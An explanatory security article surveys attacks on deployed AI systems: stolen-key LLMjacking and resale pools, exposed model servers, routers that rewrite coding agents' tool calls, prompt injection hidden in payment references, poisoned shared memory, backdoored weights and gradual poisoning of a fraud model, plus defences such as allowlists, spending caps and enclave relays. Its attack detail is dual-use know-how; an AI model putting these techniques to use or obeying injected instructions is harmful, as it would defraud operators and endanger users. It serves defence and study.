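# Manipulating AI Models After Deployment: Hijacked APIs, Tampered Memory and Gradual Poisoning

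## What a deployed model is made of and where it can be changed

A deployed model is a trained machine-learning model in use, along with the code, settings and stored data that shape its outputs. A bank may use one to score payments for fraud, a carmaker to recognise road signs, and a software company to answer customers' questions. Developers usually test a model before releasing it, so the results apply to the system as it was then. After release, attackers can call the model with someone else's credentials, tamper with messages sent to and from it, break into the server or phone it runs on, or, if it keeps learning from its users, pose as users and feed it misleading data.

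Two partly overlapping research traditions, adversarial machine learning and conventional cybersecurity, deal with such attacks. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts these into attacks on the training stage, when a model learns from data, and attacks on the deployment stage, when it works on new inputs. Its taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, a guide from a non-profit security foundation, covers some of these platform attacks, namely familiar break-ins whose effects are specific to AI, such as a database intrusion that changes a model's answers. Anyone responsible for a live system needs both traditions, because a cleverly chosen input and a replaced file can cause the same wrong answer.

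### The parts, and two formulas

Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's AI security framework, defines a model as code and weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The code specifies the arithmetic done with them. Much of the code usually ships separately from the weights, so whoever runs a model has at least two things to protect.

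Large language model products also depend heavily on what surrounds the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes a typical product as a model with fixed weights inside a layer of standing instructions, filters, tools and stored data. In one of Lin's examples, GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An attacker who can alter this layer could therefore change the product's behavior considerably without changing the model's weights.

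A hypothetical bank runs a fraud model on its server. The model gives each transfer a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (fraud), and the bank blocks transfers that score above a threshold. Customers pay through a phone app, which contains a small copy of the fraud model that warns them before a suspicious payment leaves the phone. The app also has a chat assistant that explains blocked payments and runs on a language model hosted by another company. Every two weeks, the bank retrains the fraud model on recent transfers.

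One line covers both the fraud model and the assistant:

output = f(input; weights, context, memory)

The function f is the code, including the rule a language model uses to pick its next word from the probabilities it computes. The context is whatever the operator or the current session supplies alongside the input. For the assistant, this means the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words), the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. For the fraud model, it is little more than the threshold and a few other settings.

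Memory is stored data that outlasts the session. The assistant may keep notes on a customer from one chat to the next. The fraud model's memory is each customer's payment history. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, explains that a fraudster can choose only a few raw attributes of a transfer, such as the amount, the recipient's account number and the time. The bank's software combines these attributes with the customer's past transactions and scores the result, so the same €900 payment can look normal for one customer and alarming for another.

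The KV cache is harder to classify. It stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. In principle it adds nothing to the formula, since the server could recompute it from the weights and the text, but in practice the server reuses what is stored there. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) deals with fleets of servers that share one cache, where a request can use results computed with a different version of the weights or at a different numerical precision. This may change the output or reduce accuracy even without an attacker. It makes sense to count the cache as part of the context, and as something an attacker could alter.

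Systems that keep learning need a second formula:

next weights = U(current weights, new data)

U is the update loop, the process by which new data from use changes a deployed model. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write essentially the same rule for data points that arrive one at a time. Their rule also includes the learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, which governs how far a single point can move the weights. An altered data point that passes through U changes the weights and can affect every later output, whereas an altered input to f spoils only one.

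The bank's update loop runs every two weeks. Most assistants built on language models have no such loop. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that most of these agents have frozen weights because constant updates are costly and complex, so anything they learn after deployment has to come through the prompt, the context or the memory. However, Lin points out that a product's logs may be used to train future models, which amounts to a very slow update loop.

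### Ways in

MITRE's *AI Model Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, lists four ways an adversary can reach a model: through the system that houses it, a public API, a product that uses it, or the physical environment where its data originates. An adversary could reach the bank's model in any of these ways.

An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. The app uses the bank's API to request a fraud score. The bank uses the outside company's API to run the assistant, and identifies itself with an API key, a secret string the company uses to determine whom to bill. Both connections are encrypted, so machines along the route can't read the messages or alter them unnoticed, but this protects the messages only between the two ends of each connection. OWASP warns that input is unencrypted while the model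 processes it. If the bank reaches the assistant through an intermediary that forwards its requests, the encrypted connection typically ends there, and the intermediary can read and change the messages.

Anyone with an account can use the product route. A fraudster, for example, can make small payments and watch which ones the bank blocks. When a model is stored on a phone, the attacker may hold the hardware itself. Google's *Risks* lists theft and reverse engineering among the dangers for models stored on devices, and OWASP adds that an attacker with a stolen copy can test inputs in private, without the rate limits and detectors that protect the original. A fraud model's physical environment is mostly people entering payments, so malware on a customer's phone can supply false transactions at the source.

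The bank can demand better evidence about a remote machine through attestation, a signed hardware report of which code is running in a protected part of that machine. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, describes a general scheme in which the machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the other party uses the result to decide whether to proceed. In one of the document's examples, a bank's back-end system might refuse to transact with a system not known to be in a good state. Attestation is limited for a model that learns, because a server can pass the check and then run the correct program on poisoned data.

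NIST lists four capabilities that an attacker of a generative system may have, and they match the formulas fairly well. With query access, the attacker controls the input. With resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read, the attacker can change the context. Model control lets the attacker change the weights, and training data control lets the attacker supply new data to U. The list omits the serving code and the connection between client and server because NIST chose to leave platforms to others, but several of the most practical attacks on deployed models target these parts.

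### Unauthorised use, altered traffic and altered models

Using a model without permission changes nothing in either formula, as long as the traffic isn't used to update the model. A thief with the bank's API key sends their own inputs and receives correct outputs, while the bank pays for the usage and its customers may never notice. When the target is a language model, this is usually called LLMjacking.

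Altering the data that passes to or from a model does different damage, because the model itself still works correctly. Either it processes the wrong input, or the app receives a different answer from the one the model gave. For example, if an intermediary changes a fraud model's "block" to "allow" on its way back to the app, the fraud check fails even though the model worked exactly as it did in testing. OWASP recommends protecting the input and output path, for instance against man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone between two parties relays altered messages.

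People use "API hijacking" to mean both unauthorised use and altered traffic, which need different defences. Replacing the API key locks out someone who stole the old one, but a dishonest intermediary will receive the new key with the next request.

Altering the model itself means changing its weights, code, standing settings or memory. OWASP calls changing the parameters of a live system "direct runtime model poisoning", and Google calls unauthorised changes to the deployment process or serving infrastructure "model deployment tampering". An attacker might simply move a threshold from 0.8 to 0.99, or might install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored fraud model might score every transfer normally except those with a certain phrase in the payment reference, which it always approves. Triggers rarely appear in standard test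 sets, as the software company Red Hat points out, so the model appears normal in testing.

Crafted inputs don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In one form of prompt injection, a fraudster hides instructions to the assistant in a payment reference. The fraudster is allowed to send payment references and hasn't broken into any system. The effect normally ends with the session, unless the assistant saves the text.

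### How long a change lasts

| Duration | What the attacker changed | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A single input or output | An intermediary rewrites one fraud score on its way to the app |
| One session | The conversation so far, or its KV cache | Hidden instructions steer the assistant until the customer closes the chat |
| Until reload | Weights or code in the server's working memory, while the file on disk stays intact | A bit flip (a stored 0 becoming 1 or the reverse) alters one weight until the server loads the file again |
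| Until someone replaces the file or deletes the entry | The weight file, the code, the system prompt or a stored memory | An intruder overwrites the blocking threshold |
| Until someone undoes the retraining | Weights, through data that the update loop has taken in | Frauds recorded as legitimate shift the model's picture of normal spending |

These durations are typical, but there are exceptions. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes KV caches as usually lasting one session and weight edits as able to persist across sessions, but a cache shared by many servers may outlast the chat that filled it. A change confined to working memory is also hard to investigate because restarting the server removes both the fault and the evidence. A checksum of the weight file, a short fingerprint that reveals any edit to the file, won't detect the change because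 the file stays the same.

A brief manipulation can also become a lasting one. OWASP describes a customer-support system in which an adversary submits a request containing a made-up returns policy. One AI agent saves a summary to a store it shares with other agents, which repeat the false policy to customers until somebody finds and removes the entry. Retraining on bad records is harder to reverse, because deleting the records does not change the current weights. The bank would have to identify the bad records, then either go back to an earlier version of the model or train again without them.

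### One-off attacks and gradual poisoning

A one-off attack works through a single change, such as an overwritten file or an altered reply. Gradual poisoning uses many small malicious inputs, each acceptable alone, that together move a learning model towards an attacker's goal. Strictly, this requires an update loop, though a frozen model with a growing memory can drift in a similar way.

NIST classifies poisoning as a training-stage attack. That label is a little misleading for a model that keeps learning, because its training continues after release. In the real incidents NIST describes, including the 2016 poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attackers produced their samples after the initial release and relied on further updates to the model.

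Gradual poisoning may follow a plan fixed in advance or respond to the model at every step. Bose and colleagues contrast a static adversary, who corrupts part of a dataset before learning begins, with a dynamic one, who watches the model change and chooses each new input accordingly. Gradual poisoning can also prepare for a sudden attack. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes a phase in which altered batches of data shift the weights over many updates, so that a final poisoned batch does more harm.

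Paladini and colleagues tested the gradual version in a setting close to the invented bank. They combined real, legitimate transfers from an Italian bank with synthetic frauds and simulated a criminal with access to thirty customers' accounts. The attacker first tests each planned fraud on their own imitation of the bank's detector, lowering the amount until the imitation accepts it. If the real detector also accepts the payment, the bank records it as legitimate and later trains the detector on it. The attacker waits for this retraining, then tries larger sums. The detector itself assigns the wrong labels, without the attacker touching the bank's files or choosing any label.

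When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the detector, it caught the attacks between 55% and 91% of the time. On average, the attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, long enough to take between €41,995 and €388,342. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, the attacks went unnoticed and took up to a million euros. These sums rest on generous assumptions about the attacker, who can observe the victims' transactions, submit payments in their names and practise on a set of real bank transfers. Paladini and colleagues describe such a set as difficult to obtain.

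## Stolen keys and exposed endpoints

LLMjacking is the use of a language model at someone else's expense, and it requires no access to the model's weights or code. According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the security firm Sysdig claims to have coined the word in May 2024, when thieves mostly wanted free use of expensive models.

By 2026, stealing access to AI models had become a trade. In November, Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes them as saying that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Mandiant works for companies that have called for help, so these are probably among the worse cases.

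### How credentials leak

Many keys leak through published code. A developer writes a key into a program so that it can call a model, then forgets to remove the key before uploading the program to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Expert Insights' *Top AI Companies Are Leaking API Secrets On GitHub, Says Wiz* (2025) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found leaked secrets at 65% of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms. Phone apps leak keys too. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* reports 647 different keys found in a collection of software samples. About 62% were for Google's Gemini models, largely because Android developers package the key with the app. If the bank's app called the assistant's host directly, rather than through the bank's own server, anyone who unpacked the app could take the key.

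A key can also become more dangerous after its owner has published it. Some Google Cloud keys served mainly to identify a project for billing, and developers put them in public web pages. When someone later enabled the Gemini API in the same project, the existing keys gained access to Gemini without warning. Briefly's *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* reports 2,863 live keys on the public internet. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one user claimed to have run up $82,314 in charges over two days in February, compared with a usual $180 a month. Google responded that it had introduced measures to detect and block attempts to access Gemini with leaked keys.

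In the attacks that Google and Mandiant studied, attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active session token, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. A company rents servers and services through its cloud account, so the account's credentials often give access to much more than one model.

Hosting platforms, which run other companies' software, became a third major source of stolen keys in October 2026. They store each customer's API keys as environment variables, settings that the platform passes to a program when it starts. Keeping keys out of the code this way is standard advice, but it puts many companies' keys in one place. Even if the platform encrypts the keys, it must be able to decrypt them whenever a customer's program starts.

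An intruder exploited this arrangement at the hosting platform Railway. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder used an unknown flaw in the build system to reach a machine holding a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. The intruder then searched the database for variables with names like those of AI providers' keys. Railway's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the first exploit at 07:28 UTC on 20 October and its discovery at 13:58. Before being expelled on 21 October, the intruder decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway estimates the resulting misuse of AI keys at $740,000.

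Wiz counted at least nine such platforms with incidents in October and published the list on 30 October in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). It kept adding to the list, which had 14 names after an incident disclosed on 5 November, according to Infobae, and later 15, according to iTnews. The list covers disclosed break-ins, not confirmed LLMjacking, and several of the platforms added in November had released no technical details. Wiz found no shared vulnerability and too little evidence to blame one group for all the incidents.

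### Testing, waiting and resale

Thieves usually test a key before they use or sell it. Google's researchers describe one group that collected keys from GitHub and tested them by asking each provider for a reply of one token, the short piece of text by which providers bill. Intezer's researchers checked their 647 keys by asking each provider for its list of models, without sending a prompt.

Read and McCarthy tracked two corporate keys stolen from one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone at a residential internet address tried both while testing keys from several organisations in a one-minute sweep. A request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but one for Claude Opus 5.5 then succeeded. Over the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day, and the calls on the two keys came about a minute apart. This pattern suggests that a single program was checking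 that the keys still worked.

Heavy use of the first key began on the fourth day, when someone tried it on one model after another and then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. About 90% of the calls succeeded. The second key turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, Infobae reports, and a single address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. At list prices, the two cases together probably cost more than $100,000.

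The delay was longer in an older experiment from June 2024, when researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes but didn't use it heavily until about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Little activity in the week after a leak is therefore poor evidence that nobody has the key.

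Resale services pool stolen keys and sell access to AI models through them. When a customer sends a request, the service picks a key from the pool, forwards the request to the real provider, returns the reply and records the customer's usage. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these services "transfer stations" and found that many run on the same few open-source programs. Pooling also hides the theft, because operators can spread requests across many keys so that no victim's bill stands out. One proxy that Sysdig examined held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*.

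CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an intruder who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in May before the cloud provider began to throttle them. The requests varied widely in length and in the models they called, as requests from many paying customers would. Some were very short and went to one large model, probably to check that the service was still up.

Prices are low enough to explain the demand. One service in Google's November report sold "unlimited" use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A supplier to that service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in costs. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account. Some buyers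 are developers looking for a bargain, and others run attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* covers a criminal hacking tool that uses stolen keys supplied by the buyer, so the keys' owners pay for break-in attempts on other people's systems. Railway suspects, but has not established, that some of its customers' keys were used for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Buyers also take a risk, because a resale service can read their prompts and alter the replies.

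### What a stolen credential permits

The harm depends on the permissions attached to the credential. At the bank, they might look like this:

| Permission | What a thief could do |
|---|---|
| Run the model | Send prompts at the bank's expense |
| Read stored files | Copy documents that the bank uploaded for the assistant |
| Edit stored files or prompts | Change the assistant's instructions or the policies it quotes to customers |
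| Fine-tune and deploy models | Train an altered version and put it in the assistant's place |
| Manage the account | Create more keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts |

The first two permissions leave the assistant's answers to customers unchanged, but cost isn't always the main danger. A fraudster with a key to the bank's fraud model could test planned payments on it to find amounts that pass. The third and fourth permissions let a thief change what other people receive. If the bank's server sends the system prompt with every request, a key that can only run the model can't alter the prompt for anyone else. But if the hosting company stores the prompt, a credential with editing rights can change the answers every customer gets.

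Documented cases of this second kind seem to be rare. The closest is an intrusion described in Google's September 2026 report; ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* retells it in Japanese. An attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on an enterprise AI service, deployed new AI software and created an account with editing rights. The attacker also ran a system that answered questions using the victim's data. The editing rights may well have been enough to change the company's existing AI services, but the article mentions only new ones, run at the victim's expense. Fireworks AI, the first platform on Wiz's list, found no evidence that its intruder had reached models or training data.

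Another case, if confirmed, would qualify only in part, because the attackers would have altered software around a model rather than the model itself. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, said that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers get into Cursor, whose store for coding add-ons then distributed a malicious extension. Cursor said that up to 5,000 users may have received it. Stamos called this account preliminary, and Infobae notes that neither company has confirmed the link.

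Few cases are known, perhaps because resellers earn nothing by changing a victim's answers, and doing so might draw attention to a key they want to keep. Such changes are also harder to discover than LLMjacking, which shows up on the victim's bill. An edited instruction may produce only a few odd answers, so some cases could have gone unnoticed.

### Exposed servers

Companies that run a language model on their own machines sometimes leave its endpoint, the address where it accepts requests, open to the internet without a password, so an intruder doesn't need a stolen key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports what the security company Pillar Security found when it set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. One group scanned the internet for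 open servers, a second tested them, typically two to eight hours after public scans, and a marketplace sold access at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

These figures measure attempted attacks, not the number of companies successfully attacked. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. An intruder on one of these servers may gain access to those resources, which is much more than free text generation.

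Some attackers run AI models on other people's servers. Google's researchers found scripts that look for exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models locally, and install a model of the attackers' choice, according to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*. The owner then pays for the electricity and hardware. LB.ua describes criminal and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group, installing models on cloud servers they have broken into. Sysdig found an attack tool, apparently still in testing, that used somebody else's open Ollama server.

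None of these reports mentions an intruder replacing a model that the owner was using. In principle, a server that lets strangers install models may also let them delete a model or put a different one under the same name, so they could change the answers users get without breaking in again.

Gateways, which hold the keys to several AI providers and pass requests on to them, are especially valuable targets. Wiz found that nearly one in ten public installations of the gateway LiteLLM still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Requiring a password and keeping the server off the public internet would stop most opportunistic attackers, but not someone who exploits a flaw in the serving software.

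### How the defences would have fared

Narrow permissions would have helped most where intruders changed the account. In CrowdStrike's case, the first attempts to use a model failed because the company had never filled in a required form. The stolen identity had administrator rights, so the intruder probably filled it in. In several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves turned on AI services that had been off. Intruders could have done neither with a credential that lacked the right to enable services.

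Restricting a key's permissions does less to limit the volume of calls. Attackers made more than a million successful calls with the second key Wiz followed, even though it had restrictions. The first key worked in any region in the world, and because requests were spread across regions, the provider throttled only about 6% of them. A key tied to one region and one model would probably have been slower and less attractive to resell.

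Short-lived credentials would help against the pattern Wiz found, because a key that expired after an hour would have been useless four or seven days later. The one-hour limit wouldn't have stopped the first test or a two-minute flood, and Unit 42 has handled cases in which stolen credentials reached a transfer station within minutes. Expiry also fails if the thief can issue replacements. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case used a long-term key to create temporary ones. Google's researchers explain in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* that another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits.

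A spending cap limits losses however the thief got in. The victim who lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours was losing about $2,000 a minute. A cap of $10,000 a day would have cut off the thief after about five minutes if the provider enforced it immediately. It would also have cut off the company's own users, so a bank might prefer a separate cap for each key. Caps need protection too, because thieves with privileged accounts can remove billing limits and disable alerts, according to Unit 42.

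Alerts based on request volume can catch heavy misuse but miss an attacker's test requests. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 20,000 requests a day and an alert goes off when usage doubles. One test request adds 0.005%. Even 120 checks a day, the most Wiz saw in the quiet period, add only 0.6%, far less than the difference in traffic between a Monday and a Sunday. A request for a list of models uses no tokens, so an alert based on token consumption would miss it too. If the volume threshold were low enough to catch test requests, ordinary traffic would set off the alert constantly.

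It makes more sense to check where a request comes from and what the sender is asking for. Both of Wiz's keys had been used heavily from the hosting platform's machines before somebody tried them from a residential address. An alert on the first call from an unfamiliar network could have warned the owners days before the bulk traffic. Unit 42 goes further and recommends restricting access to approved networks, so that a stolen key doesn't work elsewhere. Neither measure helps much against an intruder who sends requests from inside the company's own cloud account.

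The owner of a leaked key has to cancel it with the provider that issued it. Fireworks warned customers that deleting a stored key from a hosting platform leaves the original valid. On 21 October, Railway asked AI providers to revoke its customers' keys and told all users to replace every stored secret (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). But Railway had paused deployments while it investigated, so customers could not yet release new versions of their software.

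## Intermediaries that alter replies or swap the model

An API router is a service that passes requests and replies between a client and model providers, and it can read both the requests and the replies. Developers use routers to reach many models with one key, to switch models when a provider is down, and to pay less. Some routers are established commercial services or gateways that companies run themselves. Others are anonymous resale services, some of which run on stolen keys. A dishonest operator can copy secrets, rewrite requests and replies, or pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

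### One request through a router

Suppose the bank's server reaches the assistant's language model through a router, and a customer asks why a €900 payment is on hold. The server opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the system prompt, the question and a list of tools, which are actions the bank's software can carry out at the model's request, such as looking up or releasing a payment. That connection ends at the router, which reads the request, chooses a provider, attaches its own API key for that provider and opens a second encrypted connection. The router also reads the reply before passing it to the bank.

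*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) explains that the router's operator doesn't have to break any encryption, because the client is configured to send its requests to the router. Routers can also form chains. In one example, a developer buys access from a reseller, who gets it from an aggregator. The aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which calls the company hosting the model. Everyone along this route can read the messages, but the developer chose only the reseller.

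A reply can contain prose for a person and tool calls, which are structured instructions that the client software carries out. A customer who reads an altered reason for the hold may believe it or may phone the bank. But if the router changes "look up payment" to "release payment", the bank's software may send the money before anyone reads the reply. The altered call names a real tool and has valid arguments, so nothing obvious would make the software reject it. The router can leave the accompanying explanation unchanged.

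The danger is greatest with coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. One altered command can install an attacker's software with the developer's permissions. A router can also change one letter in the name of a package, a ready-made piece of code, so that the computer downloads a malicious package from the usual site. That package stays on the computer after the developer stops using the router.

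### How often routers tamper

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, including 28 paid ones from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control.

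Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones tampered only under certain conditions. One started after 50 normal requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval on a project written in Rust or Go. The researchers also sent canary credentials through the routers, which are working cloud keys that exist only to reveal when someone uses them. Someone later used canaries that had passed through 17 of the free routers, and one router's traffic led to the theft of less than $50 in cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

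These counts come from the part of the market where trouble is most likely. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that they can't be applied to reputable services, and that a canary may have leaked at a later hop rather than at the router under test. Finding one malicious router out of 28 is compatible with a true rate among paid routers of anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. However, nine is probably a minimum for this sample, because the tests would have missed a router that misbehaves only under conditions they never met.

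In two further studies, Liu and colleagues looked at how ordinary users' traffic reaches people who shouldn't have it. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of relays had used the key.

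The researchers also set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other operators then routed traffic through them. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, including those from 440 Codex sessions that exposed 99 credentials. The researchers could have altered commands in all 440 sessions, and in 401 of them the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Users could not see that their requests were passing through a decoy.

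A company that hosts its own gateway avoids dishonest operators but still depends on the gateway's software. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials. A separate flaw, which LiteLLM fixed in August, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

### What coding agents do with altered replies

Tampering matters only if the client acts on it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would block malicious tool calls. They wrote 400 such calls and inserted each into three real programming tasks, which gave 1,200 runs per configuration. In July 2026 they reported that no agent had blocked any of the calls.

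The result was the same for crude and subtle tampering. In the crudest version, the router replaced the model's reply with a malicious call. More careful versions added the call to the genuine reply or rewrote the explanation to match it. In the subtlest version, the router generated a new reply by blending the probabilities from two runs of the same model, only one of which had instructions to include the malicious action. This left no visible boundary between genuine and inserted text.

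Stricter built-in settings didn't help either. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but in this setup the restriction was an instruction to the model, so it didn't stop the malicious call, which came from the router. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the result doesn't show whether human approval would help.

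The agents also mostly finished their tasks, with success rates falling by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points depending on the model. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would often not have noticed anything wrong.

### Altered questions

An intermediary can change the question instead of the reply. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Injecting Falsehoods*, using factual questions that language models could otherwise answer correctly. They appended an instruction to give a wrong answer, put a relevant false statement before the question, or added an unrelated fact as a distraction. The instruction worked best, succeeding up to about 85.3% of the time.

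Models were often unusually uncertain when they gave these wrong answers, so Fastowski and colleagues trained a classifier to detect attacked queries from this uncertainty. Its average AUC reached about 94.8%. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen attacked query as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. However, the dishonest intermediary can also alter the uncertainty figures if the client receives them through it.

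### Defences on the client's side

The client can inspect a tool call before carrying it out, but has no original to compare it with.

| Defence | Result in tests | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist: block downloads from unlisted sites and installation of unlisted packages | Blocked 100% of injections in Liu and colleagues' test and 31–44% in Fu and colleagues' | The attacker uses a listed site, or does harm without downloading anything |
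| Anomaly screening: score each call for unusual features | Flagged 89% of plain injections and 50% of package swaps | The attacker makes the call look ordinary |
| Review by another language model | Blocked 39–64% | The call seems reasonable for the task, or the review passes through the same router |
| Tamper-resistant log of requests and replies | Prevents nothing, but helps an investigation | The command has already run |

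The two allowlist results differ because the studies tested different attacks. Liu and colleagues generated commands that fetched something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package, both of which the allowlist checks for. When they assumed the attacker knew about the allowlist, it stopped none of the attacks. Fu and colleagues' malicious calls included edits that planted bugs in the developer's code, which may not involve any website or package. Their lower figure is probably a better estimate of how well an allowlist works against varied attacks.

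False alarms limit how strict a client can be. In Liu and colleagues' test, the allowlist wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, and anomaly screening wrongly flagged 6.7%. With the reviewing models that Fu and colleagues tried, between 9% and 53% of blocked calls were harmless. These reviewers also connected directly to their providers. A company that can arrange this for its reviewer could often do the same for the agent, which would remove the router.

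Human approval limits the damage from an altered call, as do sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks a command can reach. But a tired developer may approve a package name with one wrong letter. None of these measures reveals a router that only copies secrets, because it leaves the traffic unchanged. The client can only keep secrets out of its requests, or replace the ones it has sent once it has reason to distrust the router.

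### A router that can't read the traffic

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, instead remove the operator's access to the text. Their router, AEGIS, has a small relay that runs in an enclave, a protected part of a machine whose memory the operator can't read or change. Billing, customer accounts and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary system.

Before sending a request, a small program on the client's machine asks the enclave for attestation, a signed report of which code is running. The program checks that the report is fresh, that it belongs to this connection, and that the code matches a version the client has already reviewed. It sends the request only if all three checks pass. The relay forwards the text unchanged to a provider on a fixed list built into its code and returns the reply unchanged. The operator's system can pick a name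 from the list but can't supply an address.

The operator still learns the provider, the account, the token count, and the size and timing of messages. Because a streamed reply arrives in small encrypted pieces, an observer can work out the length of each token from their sizes and partly reconstruct the text. Padding the pieces to equal sizes would hide the lengths, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

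When Xie and colleagues ran the attacks from Liu and colleagues' study, all of them succeeded against an ordinary router and none succeeded against AEGIS. AEGIS's trusted relay is only 851 lines long, so a customer can realistically review it. In a small trial with ten planted flaws, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

The relay adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while a model call takes about a second. The same relay without an enclave adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for about two milliseconds of the delay. The relay slows large requests more, adding 183 milliseconds at four megabytes.

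AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest, the public system of website certificates works, the reviewed code has no hidden flaw, and the enclave hardware is sound. It leaves physical attacks out of scope. One of the prototype's three destinations is OpenRouter, which is itself a router and reads plain text, so AEGIS protects that traffic only as far as OpenRouter.

Several physical attacks published in 2025 cast doubt on the hardware assumption. Battering RAM bypassed Intel and AMD protections by inserting a circuit board costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe encrypted memory traffic and recover keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid-looking report for code that runs outside any enclave.

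All three attacks require physical access to the server, and none targeted the Amazon enclaves on which the AEGIS prototype runs. An operator who rents a machine from Amazon normally can't open it, so the client trusts Amazon to keep others away from the hardware. An operator with Intel or AMD servers in its own building would have a much better chance of cheating. A client should therefore ask who has physical access to the machine as well as which code it runs.

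### Silent model substitution

A router or hosting company can also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. The substitute may be a different model or a quantised copy of the right one, which needs less memory because it stores each weight with fewer bits. Customers can rarely tell whether the model has been swapped by reading a few replies, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt in many ways.

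Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, therefore treat the question as a comparison of two probability distributions. An honest service satisfies

P_served(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x)

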